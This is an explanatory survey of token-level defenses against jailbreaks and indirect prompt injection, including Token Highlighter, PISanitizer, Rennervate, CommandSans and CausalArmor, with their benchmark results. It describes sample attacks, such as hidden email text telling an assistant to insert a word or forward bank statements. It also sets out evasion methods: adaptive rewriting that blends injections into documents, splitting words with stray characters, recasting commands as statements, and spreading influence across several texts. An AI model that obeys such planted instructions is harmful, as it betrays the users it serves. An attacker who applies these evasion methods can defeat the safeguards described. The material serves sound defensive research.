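# Defenses that intervene only on risky-looking tokens, and how attackers evade the selection

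## What it means to defend a model token by token

A token-level defense protects a large language model by acting only on the tokens that look dangerous. Tokens are the units of text the model reads and writes, often words or parts of words. The defense scores each token, selects the ones that look dangerous, and then deletes them, weakens them or changes how the model processes them. Researchers build such defenses to stop users who try to get a model to produce content it should refuse, and outsiders who hide instructions in the web pages, emails and documents that a model handles for somebody else. Designers like the approach because it is precise, but it does nothing about dangerous tokens it fails to select.

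### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which range from single characters to whole words. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. According to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the stack can have anywhere from 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs one vector of the same length per token. The vector a layer outputs for a token is that token's hidden state at that layer.

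Layers mix information between tokens through attention, which computes a token's new vector partly as a weighted sum over the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a sentence about a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired. The embedding of "it" is the same in every sentence, but a few layers up its hidden state draws heavily on "chicken" and "road". In a left-to-right model, a hidden state can reflect earlier text but not later text.

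A score computed from a token's hidden state is much more informative than one computed from its embedding alone, because the hidden state also reflects everything that came before the token. Deleting a token from the text removes it completely, but if a defense instead changes the token's hidden state at, say, the twentieth layer, later tokens could already have picked up information from it in the first nineteen.

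### Who the attacker is

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, who writes prompts to get around restrictions on the model's output. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a web page, and plants an instruction there. This attacker may never use the system, and the primary user is often the one harmed. The attack is possible because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of tokens. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data.

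Attackers use injections of this kind in real email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analyzed. One message contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden text for the assistant that summarizes the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could lead the assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

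Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different remedies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that a jailbreak prompt is hostile and refusing it is often the right response, while under an injection the user's request remains legitimate and the model still has to carry it out. Removing the bad tokens therefore suits injection well, because it can leave the user's request intact. The purpose of removing them from a jailbreak is less clear, because a harmful request without its harmful words may be one that nobody wanted answered.

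### The selector and the intervention

Write the input as a sequence of tokens, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A selector S computes a score sᵢ(x) for each token and marks those whose score exceeds a threshold τ:

S(x) = { i : sᵢ(x) > τ }

An intervention T then changes only the marked tokens, and the model M answers T(x, S(x)) instead of x. If the intervention works on hidden states, the change happens inside M, but S still selects the tokens and T still changes them. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes almost exactly this scheme. In its system, Rennervate, a detector labels every token of the retrieved text and a sanitizer removes the flagged ones. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also cleans the text before the model answers. It focuses on long documents, where a planted instruction is such a small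 part of the text that existing detectors often miss it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an email about a meeting that has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. The email also contains a sentence in invisible type instructing any AI assistant to put the word "marmalade" in its summary, and without a defense, the assistant may do so. The email is 60 tokens long, and 14 of those tokens are in the planted sentence. A defense's selector might give the 14 planted tokens scores near 0.9 and the rest scores near 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the intervention deletes the planted tokens, and the model produces a normal summary from the remaining 46.

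The selector can fail in several ways. A crude one that marks anything phrased as a command would delete "Bring the budget draft", which is an instruction to the human. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) trains its token classifier to mark instructions aimed at an AI and leave those aimed at people. The selector might also catch only ten of the fourteen tokens and leave a fragment that still contains the silly word, in which case the outcome depends on how the model interprets the fragment. Or the sender might reword the sentence until every token scores 0.4. That is a miss, because S(x) is empty and the model receives the email exactly as the sender wrote it.

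### Why not block everything, or change everything?

The simplest alternative is to run a detector over the whole email and withhold the email if the detector fires. This blocks the planted instruction about marmalade, but the user also loses the news about Thursday's meeting. Zhong and colleagues describe this outcome as a denial of service. An attacker who only wants the user to miss the meeting can cause it by planting an instruction obvious enough to trigger the detector.

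Das and colleagues measured how much blocking can reduce an agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, a test suite in which an AI agent performs 97 practical tasks such as managing email and booking travel. With no defense, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks when nobody was attacking, and one of the suite's standard attacks succeeded 35% of the time. A detector that halted the agent whenever it fired cut the attack's success rate to zero, but it also cut task completion without an attack to 7%. Some of that drop came from the detector's inaccuracy rather than from blocking itself, because every alarm on clean input is false and a more accurate detector would have raised fewer. But some false alarms are unavoidable, and as Das and colleagues note, real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless. If one email in 10,000 carries an injection and a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean mail, it withholds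 about a hundred harmless emails for each hostile one it sees. A filter that made the same mistakes on individual tokens would remove some harmless words but usually leave the email readable.

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) presents a defense that works at a level between the token and the whole input. It isolates malicious directives sentence by sentence and keeps the surrounding text. This would work as well as token deletion on the marmalade email, because the planted instruction is its own sentence. It would work less well if the sender had put the instruction in the sentence about Thursday.

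The alternative is to treat every token alike, for instance by paraphrasing the whole email before the model reads it. NIST warns that such rewriting may be expensive and may make the model perform worse. The sentence-level paper also reports that the paraphrasing model frequently follows the planted instruction during the rewrite, so the paraphrase may already contain what the attacker asked for. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes a lighter uniform treatment, in which the developer adds a few specially optimized tokens to the input, whatever it contains, and can leave them out when usefulness matters more than security. One advantage of uniform treatments over selective ones is that they have no selector for an attacker to fool.

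Selective intervention can also reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless but contains an alarming word. A filter that judges the whole prompt may refuse it, while a defense that weakens only that word may well leave a question the model can answer. Selectivity can save computation too, because an expensive intervention runs only where the selector flags something. But the saving isn't guaranteed, since the selector has to run on every input. Geng and colleagues' system takes about 1.8 seconds to sanitize a text of several thousand tokens.

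### Deciding per token and deciding per prompt

A gated defense intervenes only when a detector or selector fires. A per-token gate selects a set of tokens, S(x), and the defense intervenes only on those. In the marmalade email, it marks fourteen tokens. A per-prompt gate gives a single yes or no for the entire input, so it flags the email as a whole. On a yes, the system refuses, discards the document, or steers the model's hidden states throughout the input.

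Per-token and per-prompt gates are easy to confuse because many per-prompt gates also start from token scores, then pool them into one decision, for example by taking the maximum or the mean. Rennervate contains both kinds of gate. It averages each token's score with those of its neighbors and flags suspicious tokens. It classifies the whole text as an injection if the longest unbroken run of flagged tokens is long enough, but its sanitizer removes flagged tokens regardless of the run's length. Rennervate can therefore remove a short suspicious phrase from a text it classifies as clean.

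Published evidence on evasion covers both per-prompt and per-token gates, and a result for one does not necessarily apply to the other. To pass a per-prompt gate, an attacker has to get a single score below a threshold, while passing a per-token gate requires keeping the score low for every token the attack depends on. The per-token gate is probably harder to pass with a fixed sentence, but the attacker can choose how many tokens to use and how much each contributes to the attack.

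### How researchers test these defenses

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targeted behaviors, for which the attacker gets what they wanted. The two rates can differ greatly. An attacker who tries 100 prompts for each of 50 forbidden behaviors and succeeds exactly once per behavior has a success rate of 1% by attempts and 100% by behaviors.

A low attack success rate means little by itself, since a model that is switched off has a rate of zero. He and colleagues therefore ask for two more numbers. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the assistant still completes the user's task, and benign utility is the share of clean cases in which it does. In the email example, the attack succeeds when "marmalade" appears in the summary, utility under attack depends on whether the summary still reports the Thursday meeting, and benign utility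 depends on how the assistant handles ordinary mail. For jailbreak defenses, the over-refusal rate measures much the same thing as benign utility.

Evaluations also differ in whether the attacker can react to the defense. In a static evaluation, researchers run the defense against a fixed set of attacks. In an adaptive one, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defense, or revises it after seeing what happens. How much the attacker can learn depends on access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish full access to the model's weights and internal states (white-box), access to the scores the model assigns to possible outputs, and access to its replies only. Defenses with a selector can also reveal which tokens the selector marked. Das and colleagues showed the human experts testing their system which parts of each email the defense had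 removed, so that the experts could refine their next attempt.

Defenses do much worse in adaptive tests than in static ones. Nasr et al. attacked 12 published defenses adaptively and got success rates above 90% against most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. He et al. compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks against each of seven injection defenses and against the undefended model. On a small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The true gap may be smaller, because the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive figure from 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. There is little doubt that adaptive attacks succeed more often, however, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

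Defenses without a selector can also be broken. Two of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke are uniform. One marks off part of the prompt with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

### What the attacker has to beat

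With a selective defense the attacker has two ways to win, and the overall chance of success is the sum of both:

P(success) = P(miss) · P(success | miss) + P(caught) · P(success | caught)

Improving the intervention shrinks only the second term. Even an intervention that neutralizes everything it touches leaves the first term unchanged, because when the selector misses completely, the defended and undefended models receive the same input. An attacker who can keep the selector from firing therefore doesn't need to defeat the intervention.

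Evading the selector may be hard, because the text that slips past it must also still work on the model, and these two demands may conflict. Geng and colleagues hope that they do. Their selector marks tokens according to how strongly they drive the model to follow an instruction, so a more compelling injection should also be easier to detect. By contrast, He and colleagues are less hopeful about defenses that judge the text itself, since an attacker can keep the goal of an injection and change the wording that the defense inspects. Whether the demands conflict for a given defense depends on whether its selector scores something the attack needs. The sender of the marmalade email might drop the telltale sentence and spread the request over all 60 tokens, and the defense would then have to find an instruction that is not located in any particular token.

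## Selecting tokens by their influence on the model

An attack works only if its tokens change what the model does, so a selector can try to score that influence directly. Selective defenses have used three measures of influence: how much the output would shift if a token's embedding changed slightly, how much attention the model gives a token, and how the output changes when a piece of the text is missing.

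### Token Highlighter

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, use small changes to embeddings to defend against jailbreaks. They start from the observation that a jailbroken model often begins its reply by agreeing to help. Before the model answers a prompt, Token Highlighter computes how likely the model is to begin with one fixed sentence, y = "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." If eᵢ is the embedding of token i, the affirmation loss is

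L = −log P(y | e₁, …, eₙ)

A low loss means that the model is inclined to agree. Each token then gets the score

sᵢ = ‖∇ log P(y | e₁, …, eₙ)‖₂, with the gradient taken with respect to eᵢ.

The gradient gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with each coordinate of the embedding. The score is the length of the gradient vector. A high score means that a small change to the token's embedding would noticeably change how likely the model is to agree.

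The defense selects the fraction α of tokens with the highest scores and multiplies their embeddings by a factor β between 0 and 1:

eᵢ′ = β · eᵢ if token i is selected, and eᵢ′ = eᵢ otherwise.

Hu and colleagues call this soft removal, since β = 0 would remove the token entirely. They set α to 0.25 throughout, and β to 0.3 for one test model and 0.5 for the other.

Suppose a model refuses to reveal the recipe for a company's secret sauce. A user asks for it in five tokens and appends three tokens of gibberish that an automated search found to weaken the refusal. The tokens of the request score 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and the gibberish scores 0.9, 1.4 and 0.6. The defense selects the highest-scoring quarter of the eight tokens, which are the two that scored 1.4 and 0.9. It multiplies their embeddings by β = 0.3, so an embedding of (2.0, −1.0) shrinks to (0.6, −0.3) without changing direction.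 The third gibberish token is left unchanged. If the gibberish is now too weak to prevent the refusal, the model doesn't reveal the recipe.

The score measures how much a token affects the probability of y but ignores the direction, so a word that pushes the model toward refusing can score as high as one that pushes it toward agreeing. Token Highlighter selects the top-scoring quarter of every prompt, including harmless ones, instead of using a fixed threshold. Hu and colleagues found that it mostly marked punctuation and words like "How" and "Please" on ordinary questions. It therefore intervenes on every prompt, and it misses dangerous tokens outside the top quarter.

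### What the selection contributes

Hu and colleagues used six methods to turn each of 100 harmful requests into jailbreaks. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, their defense lowered the average attack success rate from 73.0% to 14.2%. Among competing defenses that kept the model useful, the best was Gradient Cuff, a detector that blocks whole prompts, which lowered the rate to 24.3%. The other model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, was so hard to jailbreak that every defense brought the rate close to zero, so its results are little help in comparing them.

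Hu and colleagues also shrank randomly chosen tokens. This stopped fewer attacks, which is good evidence that the gradient identifies tokens that matter. But like the targeted version, it barely changed the quality of answers to ordinary questions. The defense therefore relies on careful selection to stop attacks, but it preserves ordinary answers mainly because the shrinking is mild.

A stronger intervention makes the model less useful. Hu and colleagues combined Token Highlighter with Self Reminder, a system prompt that reminds the model to behave responsibly, and varied β. They measured usefulness by how often a judge model chose Vicuna's answers over a reference model's.

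| Defense | Attack success rate | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Self Reminder alone | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

In the suffix attacks that Hu and colleagues show, every highlighted token lies in the suffix, so the defense can weaken those tokens without garbling the harmful request, which the model can then refuse. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured how much of a model's attention went to the harmful request during a suffix attack, relative to when the request stood alone. In Gemma2-9B the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. When they ran Token Highlighter on this model and three others of similar size, smaller values of β moved attention back to the request and also lowered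 the attack success rate. This correlation doesn't prove causation, but it fits the idea that the defense works by returning the model's attention to the request.

The adaptive tests in *Token Highlighter* were encouraging. Hu and colleagues revised two of their attacks to account for the defense. The revised suffix search raised the attack success rate by 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 on LLaMA-2, and a revised attack that rewrites the prompt in ordinary prose raised it by 4 and 1. But Hu and colleagues tested their own defense with only these two attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' results with other defenses are a reason for caution about such tests. The defense also relies on one sentence of agreement to score tokens, so if a prompt gets the model to help without agreeing first, the tokens responsible may not have the highest scores.

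### PISanitizer

Geng and colleagues designed PISanitizer for indirect prompt injection. In this setting, removing the tokens that most influence the answer to the user's question also removes the passage that contains the answer. When they tried using the user's own instruction to find influential tokens, the score for answering questions on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

PISanitizer addresses this by replacing the user's instruction while it looks for the injection. It gives the document to a sanitizing model, Llama-3.1-8B in the experiments, with a prompt to follow any instructions in the document. The sanitizing model generates a single token, and the defense records the attention from that token to each token of the document. With this prompt, an instruction should receive much more attention than a passage that merely contains useful facts. According to Geng and colleagues,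 one token is enough because the first output token already reflects the injection's main influence, and stopping there keeps the defense fast.

Attention comes from many heads in many layers, each with its own set of weights, so the defense has to combine them. For token k it averages over the H heads of each layer and then takes the largest layer average:

sₖ = maxₗ (1/H) Σₕ aₖ(l, h)

where aₖ(l, h) is the attention from the output token to token k in head h of layer l. Taking the maximum prevents a layer that responds strongly to the injection from being drowned out by layers that don't.

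The defense then smooths these scores over neighboring tokens, finds the peaks, and groups peaks that are fewer than ten tokens apart. If the highest score in the strongest group exceeds a threshold, the defense deletes the whole group. It repeats the procedure up to five times in case the document contains several injections.

In the marmalade email, for example, the words naming the assistant and the marmalade might score 0.06, while the small words between them score 0.01. Deleting each token that scores above 0.02 would remove only the high-scoring words. PISanitizer would merge those words into one span and delete the whole planted sentence.

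Geng and colleagues compared the two approaches on questions that require reading several documents. With a low threshold on individual tokens, 2% of attacks succeeded, but the score on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.54. A high threshold restored the clean score, but 16% of attacks succeeded. Grouping kept the score at 0.59, and 1% of attacks succeeded.

The main results for PISanitizer cover six tasks with long documents, including summarizing government reports and completing code. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded between 27% and 100% of the time, depending on the task and the attack. With PISanitizer, none succeeded more than 4% of the time. On average, the defense removed 90% of the injected tokens and deleted less than one token per clean document.

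However, PISanitizer does not distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. On AgentDojo, the suite of agent tasks, it lowered the success rate from 82% to 71% when there were no attacks. Geng and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 affected tasks depended on an instruction in the data, such as a request to pay a bill into a certain account. Das and colleagues train CommandSans to leave some harmless instructions alone, but even a person would need to know whose account it was to decide whether to pay that bill.

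### The attacker's dilemma

Geng and colleagues argue that PISanitizer puts the attacker in a dilemma. The more effective an injection is, the more attention it should draw from the sanitizing model, so PISanitizer should delete strong injections. Weak ones get through but fail.

Let c(z) be the probability that the protected model follows an injection z while working on the user's task, and let v(z) be the peak attention that z draws from the sanitizing model. The defense is safe if every z with a high c(z) also has v(z) above the threshold. The argument only gives a reason to expect v to rise with c, which is a weaker condition. An attacker can still succeed with an injection that is compelling enough but stays below the threshold, even if the most compelling injections exceed it.

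The argument also assumes that the attack is an explicit instruction, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. If the sender of the marmalade email simply wrote that the meeting had moved to Friday, the summary would mislead the user, and PISanitizer would have no instruction to find.

PISanitizer also relies on the premise that a model pays high attention to the instructions it follows. Geng and colleagues support this by noting that a token receiving no attention cannot affect the output. That's true if no token attends to it, but PISanitizer measures only the attention from the output token. In an early layer, information can pass from an injected token to a later token, and from there to the output token in a subsequent layer. The injected token could therefore have a large effect on the output while receiving little direct attention from the output token.

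The argument also depends on the sanitizing model responding as the protected model does. The two may be different models. Geng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to protect systems as different from it as GPT-5. The two also have different prompts. An injection that fits naturally into a request to summarize a report might sway a model that is summarizing the report but have little effect on one prompted to find instructions and follow them.

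Geng and colleagues tried to break their own defense with four hand-designed attacks that exploited particular features of it, for example by trying to make the sanitizing model inactive or split up the runs of high-attention tokens. They also ran an automated search for text that would compel the protected model while drawing little attention from the sanitizing one. None of these attacks succeeded more than 4% of the time, and the search for both properties together never succeeded. Geng and colleagues report that the search's two goals conflicted, as the dilemma predicts. But the search worked by swapping tokens in a 50-token suffix for 500 rounds. Its failure shows that such text is hard to find by that method, but not whether an attacker who writes in ordinary sentences could find it.

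### What PIArena found

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tested PISanitizer against such an attacker. The platform covers 13 datasets and gives the attacker realistic goals: planting a phishing link, advertising a product, or falsely telling the user that their access has expired or the system is down. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Attack | No defense | PISanitizer |
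|---|---|---|
| Combination of standard tricks | 72% | 4% |
| Bare instruction | 56% | 11% |
| Strategy-based attack | 99% | 86% |

The first two attacks are fixed, and their results fit the dilemma quite well. The bare instruction is the weaker attack without a defense, but more of it gets past PISanitizer. A separate test on web pages was an exception, with a fixed attack succeeding 37% of the time without a defense and 38% with PISanitizer.

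The strategy-based attack is adaptive. A small language model rewrites the injection in ten general styles, the simplest of which makes it look like a plausible part of the document. If every version fails, a judge determines why, and the small model makes the injection subtler if the defense removed it or more forceful if the protected model ignored it. The attacker doesn't need access to either model's weights, but it benefits from seeing what the sanitizer removed. On one set of questions, the attack needed an average of 1.5 rounds against PISanitizer.

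Having more than one try must account for some of the jump from 4% to 86%, but probably not much. Geng and colleagues also adapted PAIR and TAP, two older attacks in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt after seeing the response. On the same question-answering dataset, each succeeded 5% of the time against PISanitizer, while the strategy-based attack succeeded 85% of the time. Without a defense, PAIR and TAP both succeeded more than 80% of the time, so they were not weak in general, and their low success against PISanitizer seems to be due to how they rewrite the prompt.

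SecAlign++, by comparison, has no selector and relies on a model fine-tuned to ignore instructions in the data it reads. On a news-summarization dataset, a gradient-based suffix search succeeded 86% of the time against SecAlign++ and 11% of the time against PISanitizer. The strategy-based attack succeeded 44% of the time against SecAlign++ and 100% of the time against PISanitizer. The dilemma argument seems to be right about attacks that depend on a conspicuous optimized suffix, and PISanitizer offers real protection against them, but the argument is wrong about injections that persuade the model while blending into the document.

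Each success in the strategy-based test means that the protected model carried out the attacker's task after PISanitizer had processed the text. The injection was compelling, and enough of it survived. In general terms, the failed premise was that the more compelling an injection is to the protected model, the more visible it is to the sanitizing model.

The reason the link failed is less certain. PIArena ran PISanitizer with its default settings, which sanitize with a Llama model, but the protected model was Qwen3-4B. The attacker also knew the user's task and could tailor the injection to it. Both facts suggest that the sanitizing model may not have responded to the injection as the protected model did. But the sanitizing model might instead have followed the injection without concentrating enough attention on it, or the rewriting might have made the instruction less explicit. Geng and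 colleagues did not run an experiment to distinguish these explanations, such as one that used the same model in both roles and reported the attention scores of successful injections.

Geng and colleagues tested the premise about explicit instructions in a separate experiment. They planted false information in documents that a model used to answer questions, so the attack might contain no instruction. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defense and 67% of the time with PISanitizer, a poor result that the original paper had predicted.

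### Measuring influence in other ways

Rennervate, the attention-based detector from Zhong and colleagues, avoids one of PISanitizer's weaknesses. It uses the protected model's own attention as the model begins to answer the user's real request, so it doesn't rely on a second model or prompt that could produce a different response. But useful facts also attract attention while the model answers a real request, so Zhong and colleagues trained a small classifier on 100,000 examples with a label for every token. The classifier learns which attention heads and which of the first 32 response tokens help distinguish an injection from ordinary content.

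Rennervate cut the attack success rate to 0.2% or less on all five models tested when the injections were like those in its training data. It was less reliable on unfamiliar material. In one new pairing of tasks, attacks on LLaMA3 still succeeded 23.9% of the time, down from 88.2%.

In Zhong and colleagues' adaptive tests, PAIR and TAP succeeded no more than 2% of the time on four of the models, but reached 19% and 9% on LLaMA3. On LLaMA2, a gradient search that tried to fool the detector directly succeeded at most 5% of the time. These results are good, but PISanitizer also withstood these kinds of attack before it failed against the strategy-based one, and PIArena's comparison doesn't include Rennervate. A developer who uses a commercial model through an interface also can't see its attention weights. Zhong and colleagues suggest running the detector on a smaller open model instead, but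 then the defense would again examine a different model from the one it protects.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence by taking text away. Their system watches an AI agent and steps in only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file. It then asks how much less likely the action would be without the user's request, and without each piece of untrusted text. For a proposed action Y, a full context C and a piece of context X, the influence of X is

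Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

where |Y| is the length of the action in tokens. CausalArmor flags an untrusted piece S if Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ, where U is the user's request and τ is an adjustable margin. At the default of τ = 0, it flags any piece that influences the action more than the user's request does.

Suppose an agent asked to summarize an inbox proposes to forward a file to a stranger, an action 20 tokens long. The action's log-probability is −4 with the full context, −5 without the user's request and −24 without a certain email. Dividing each drop by the 20 tokens gives an influence of 1/20 = 0.05 for the request and 20/20 = 1 for the email, so CausalArmor flags the email. A language model then rewrites the email to remove the instruction while keeping the facts.

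The system also blanks out the agent's reasoning after the email arrived, because the agent may already have made the instruction part of its plan. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, this step lowered the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

CausalArmor selects more coarsely than the others, because each piece is the whole output of one tool. It also covers only privileged actions, which by default don't include writing a summary, so it would do nothing about the word "marmalade" in one. Where it does apply, it can use a resource-intensive intervention sparingly. Kim and colleagues tested it in a simulated shop, where an attacker model read the conversation and tailored injections to it. CausalArmor cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%. An attacker that tried to keep the influence score low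 would be harder to withstand than one that adapts to the conversation.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do this by spreading malicious influence across several pieces of text. Removing one piece at a time is a poor test of such an attack. If two emails carry the same instruction, either is enough to cause the action, and removing one might lower the action's log-probability only from −4 to −4.2. Each email would have an influence of 0.01, well below the 0.05 of the user's request, and CausalArmor would flag neither.

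## Classifiers trained to tag dangerous tokens

A selector can also learn from labeled examples what dangerous tokens look like. CommandSans, which Das and colleagues designed against indirect prompt injection, uses a small classifier trained this way, whereas PISanitizer looks for tokens that attract a model's attention. The classifier processes whatever a tool returns to an AI agent, such as an email or a web page, and tags every token that belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI. CommandSans then deletes the tagged tokens and passes the rest to the agent.

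### Tagging every instruction to an AI

CommandSans applies an old principle of computer security, that data should not contain executable instructions. An email is data, so the system removes every instruction to an AI inside it, malicious or harmless, because the text alone is often not enough to tell the two apart. This deletes more than necessary, and Das and colleagues call it an "over-approximation" in the conference version of their abstract. In return, the classifier only has to recognize instructions to an AI, which it can usually do from the text alone.

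This choice also makes training data easier to find, because developers already use large collections of instructions to AI systems to train chat models. Realistic injections are scarce, and many of the available examples come from hacking competitions and jailbreak collections that look little like the material agents read.

To test the idea, Das and colleagues trained a second tagger to mark only malicious injections. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time against this tagger and 5.8% against CommandSans. The gap was wider on SEP, a benchmark that hides a stray question in a text and checks whether the model answers it. The model answered 68.3% of the time with no defense, 65.1% with the second tagger and 8.8% with CommandSans. The comparison isn't clean, because the second tagger was trained on different texts with cruder labels. But the SEP result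 makes sense, since a stray question isn't malicious and a tagger trained to find malicious text is unlikely to remove it.

Filters that delete instructions can also delete useful ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, describe their early filter, which discarded everything phrased as an instruction. It stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but it also deleted harmless material, such as the items on a to-do list. CommandSans avoids much of this loss by keeping instructions addressed to people, but it would still delete a programmer's notes telling AI coding assistants how to run a project's tests.

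### Training the tagger

The original version of CommandSans was trained on 4,000 harmless texts, half from a collection about using software tools and half from a collection of general requests to chatbots. GPT-4 marked the instructions to an AI in each text. In one sample email, the sender asks John to mail an application and make a payment, and a note at the end tells John's email assistant to forward his bank statements. Only the note gets a label. Das and colleagues checked 100 samples by hand in each labeling run and found fewer than 5% were wrong.

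Each token i then has a label yᵢ, which is 1 inside a marked instruction and 0 elsewhere. In the marmalade email, the 14 planted tokens would get a 1 and the other 46 a 0, including those in "Bring the budget draft". The tagger assigns each token a probability pᵢ of belonging to an instruction, and training adjusts the tagger to minimize

L = −Σᵢ [ w₁ yᵢ log pᵢ + w₀ (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

The weights w₁ and w₀ are each inversely proportional to how common their label is. If one token in ten belongs to an instruction, w₁ is nine times w₀. Without the weights, a tagger could do fairly well by labeling almost every token harmless.

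The tagger is a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder with 279 million parameters in its smaller version. An encoder reads text in both directions, so a token's score can depend on the text before and after it. The tagger processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so the system covers longer texts with overlapping windows.

Das and colleagues wanted a model too simple to follow instructions, because an attacker could otherwise write instructions that the model would follow. They demonstrated the problem by asking GPT-4 to do the tagging. An email told GPT-4 to skip part of the text, and it returned the injection untagged. An encoder that outputs only a number for each token can still make mistakes, but it can't follow instructions in an email.

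### Benchmark results

After their study with human attackers, Das and colleagues retrained CommandSans, adding about 5,400 simulated tool outputs that contained injections to the training data. On AgentDojo, the retrained version lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 34.67% to 3.48%.

| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
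| None | 69.1% | 46.9% | 34.7% |
| Detector that halts the agent | 7.2% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Tagger for malicious text only | 79.4% | 54.0% | 21.9% |
| CommandSans, original | 74.2% | 63.0% | 5.8% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 77.3% | 63.8% | 3.5% |

The detector reaches zero attack success only by halting the agent. CommandSans comes close to zero and leaves the agent more useful under attack than it was with no defense. The agent also appears more useful when there is no attack, but with only 97 tasks, that gain is probably mostly chance. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the retrained version cut attack success from 16.0% to 0.8% but also lowered task completion without an attack from 79.4% to 74.2%.

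On GPT-4o's travel tasks, the attack success rate rose from 11.4% with no defense to 22.1% with the original version, an odd increase that the averages don't show. The retrained version only brought the rate back to 11.4% on those tasks, but cut it from 62.5% to 2.1% on banking tasks.

Deleting every instruction may also hurt task performance more in practice than it does here. In *AgentDyn*, Li and Wen (2026) criticize existing agent benchmarks for containing no helpful third-party instructions, and they built 60 tasks that include them. A defense that deletes all instructions to an AI loses little performance on a benchmark where few of those instructions are useful.

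The clearest weakness appeared on BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables, news articles and answers about code. The original version lowered the attack success rate from 68.5% to 5.5% on email questions, but only from 35.5% to 35.0% on code questions. Das and colleagues inspected the code cases and found that the tagger had correctly removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them. This was consistent with its training labels, because the code was not an instruction to an AI.

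Retraining barely helped with code, where attacks still succeeded 33.0% of the time, and it made the tagger worse on the other kinds of text. The overall attack success rate on BIPIA rose from 13.8% to 26.5% after retraining, but on InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool outputs, the rate with GPT-4 fell from 29.1% to 4.6%. The tagger seems to do best on text that resembles its training data, which is a concern because outsiders can send it any kind of text.

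### Human attackers

Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack the original version. The target was an email agent that could read, search and send messages. An attacker placed one email in its inbox, and the agent then received a fixed request to summarize the messages about a certain bank. The attacker won if the agent forwarded the summaries to a stranger or sent a particular message to somebody else.

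The experts had the agent's source code and prompts and lacked only the tagger's weights. They could switch off the defense to check that an email worked without it. After each attempt, a live display showed them what the agent had done and which parts of the email the tagger had removed.

People who could see the selector's decisions made 360 submissions. The attack success rate was 34.4% with no defense and 2.82% with CommandSans, a strong result given what the attackers could see. Deleting part of an injection was evidently often enough to break it, even though the tagger marked only 41% of the tokens that the labeling model considered part of an instruction on material from the study.

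The experts found two ways past the tagger. One was to change how words split into tokens. A stray mark inside a word makes the tokenizer cut it into unfamiliar pieces, so the tagger may no longer recognize a command, but a large language model can still read the word easily. The other was to rephrase a command as a statement, so that the email described a rule or situation that called for the action. Only one submission, or about 0.3%, succeeded this way.

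To defend against attacks that alter words, Das and colleagues retrained the classifier on texts with random characters and formatting tags inserted, gradually raising the amount to 20%. An instruction with a typo is still an instruction, so the labels stayed correct and a program could generate as many examples as needed. They report that the retrained classifier stopped all the attacks of this kind that had previously succeeded.

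The noise may not account for most of the improvement. In trial runs by Das and colleagues, adding noise alone reduced the share of instruction tokens caught in the study's material from 34% to 20%, while adding the simulated tool outputs raised it to 73%. The retrained version's attack success rate of 1.69%, about six attacks in 360, is also hard to interpret, because only the one recast command should have survived. Das and colleagues trained this version after the study, so no expert had a chance to adapt to it.

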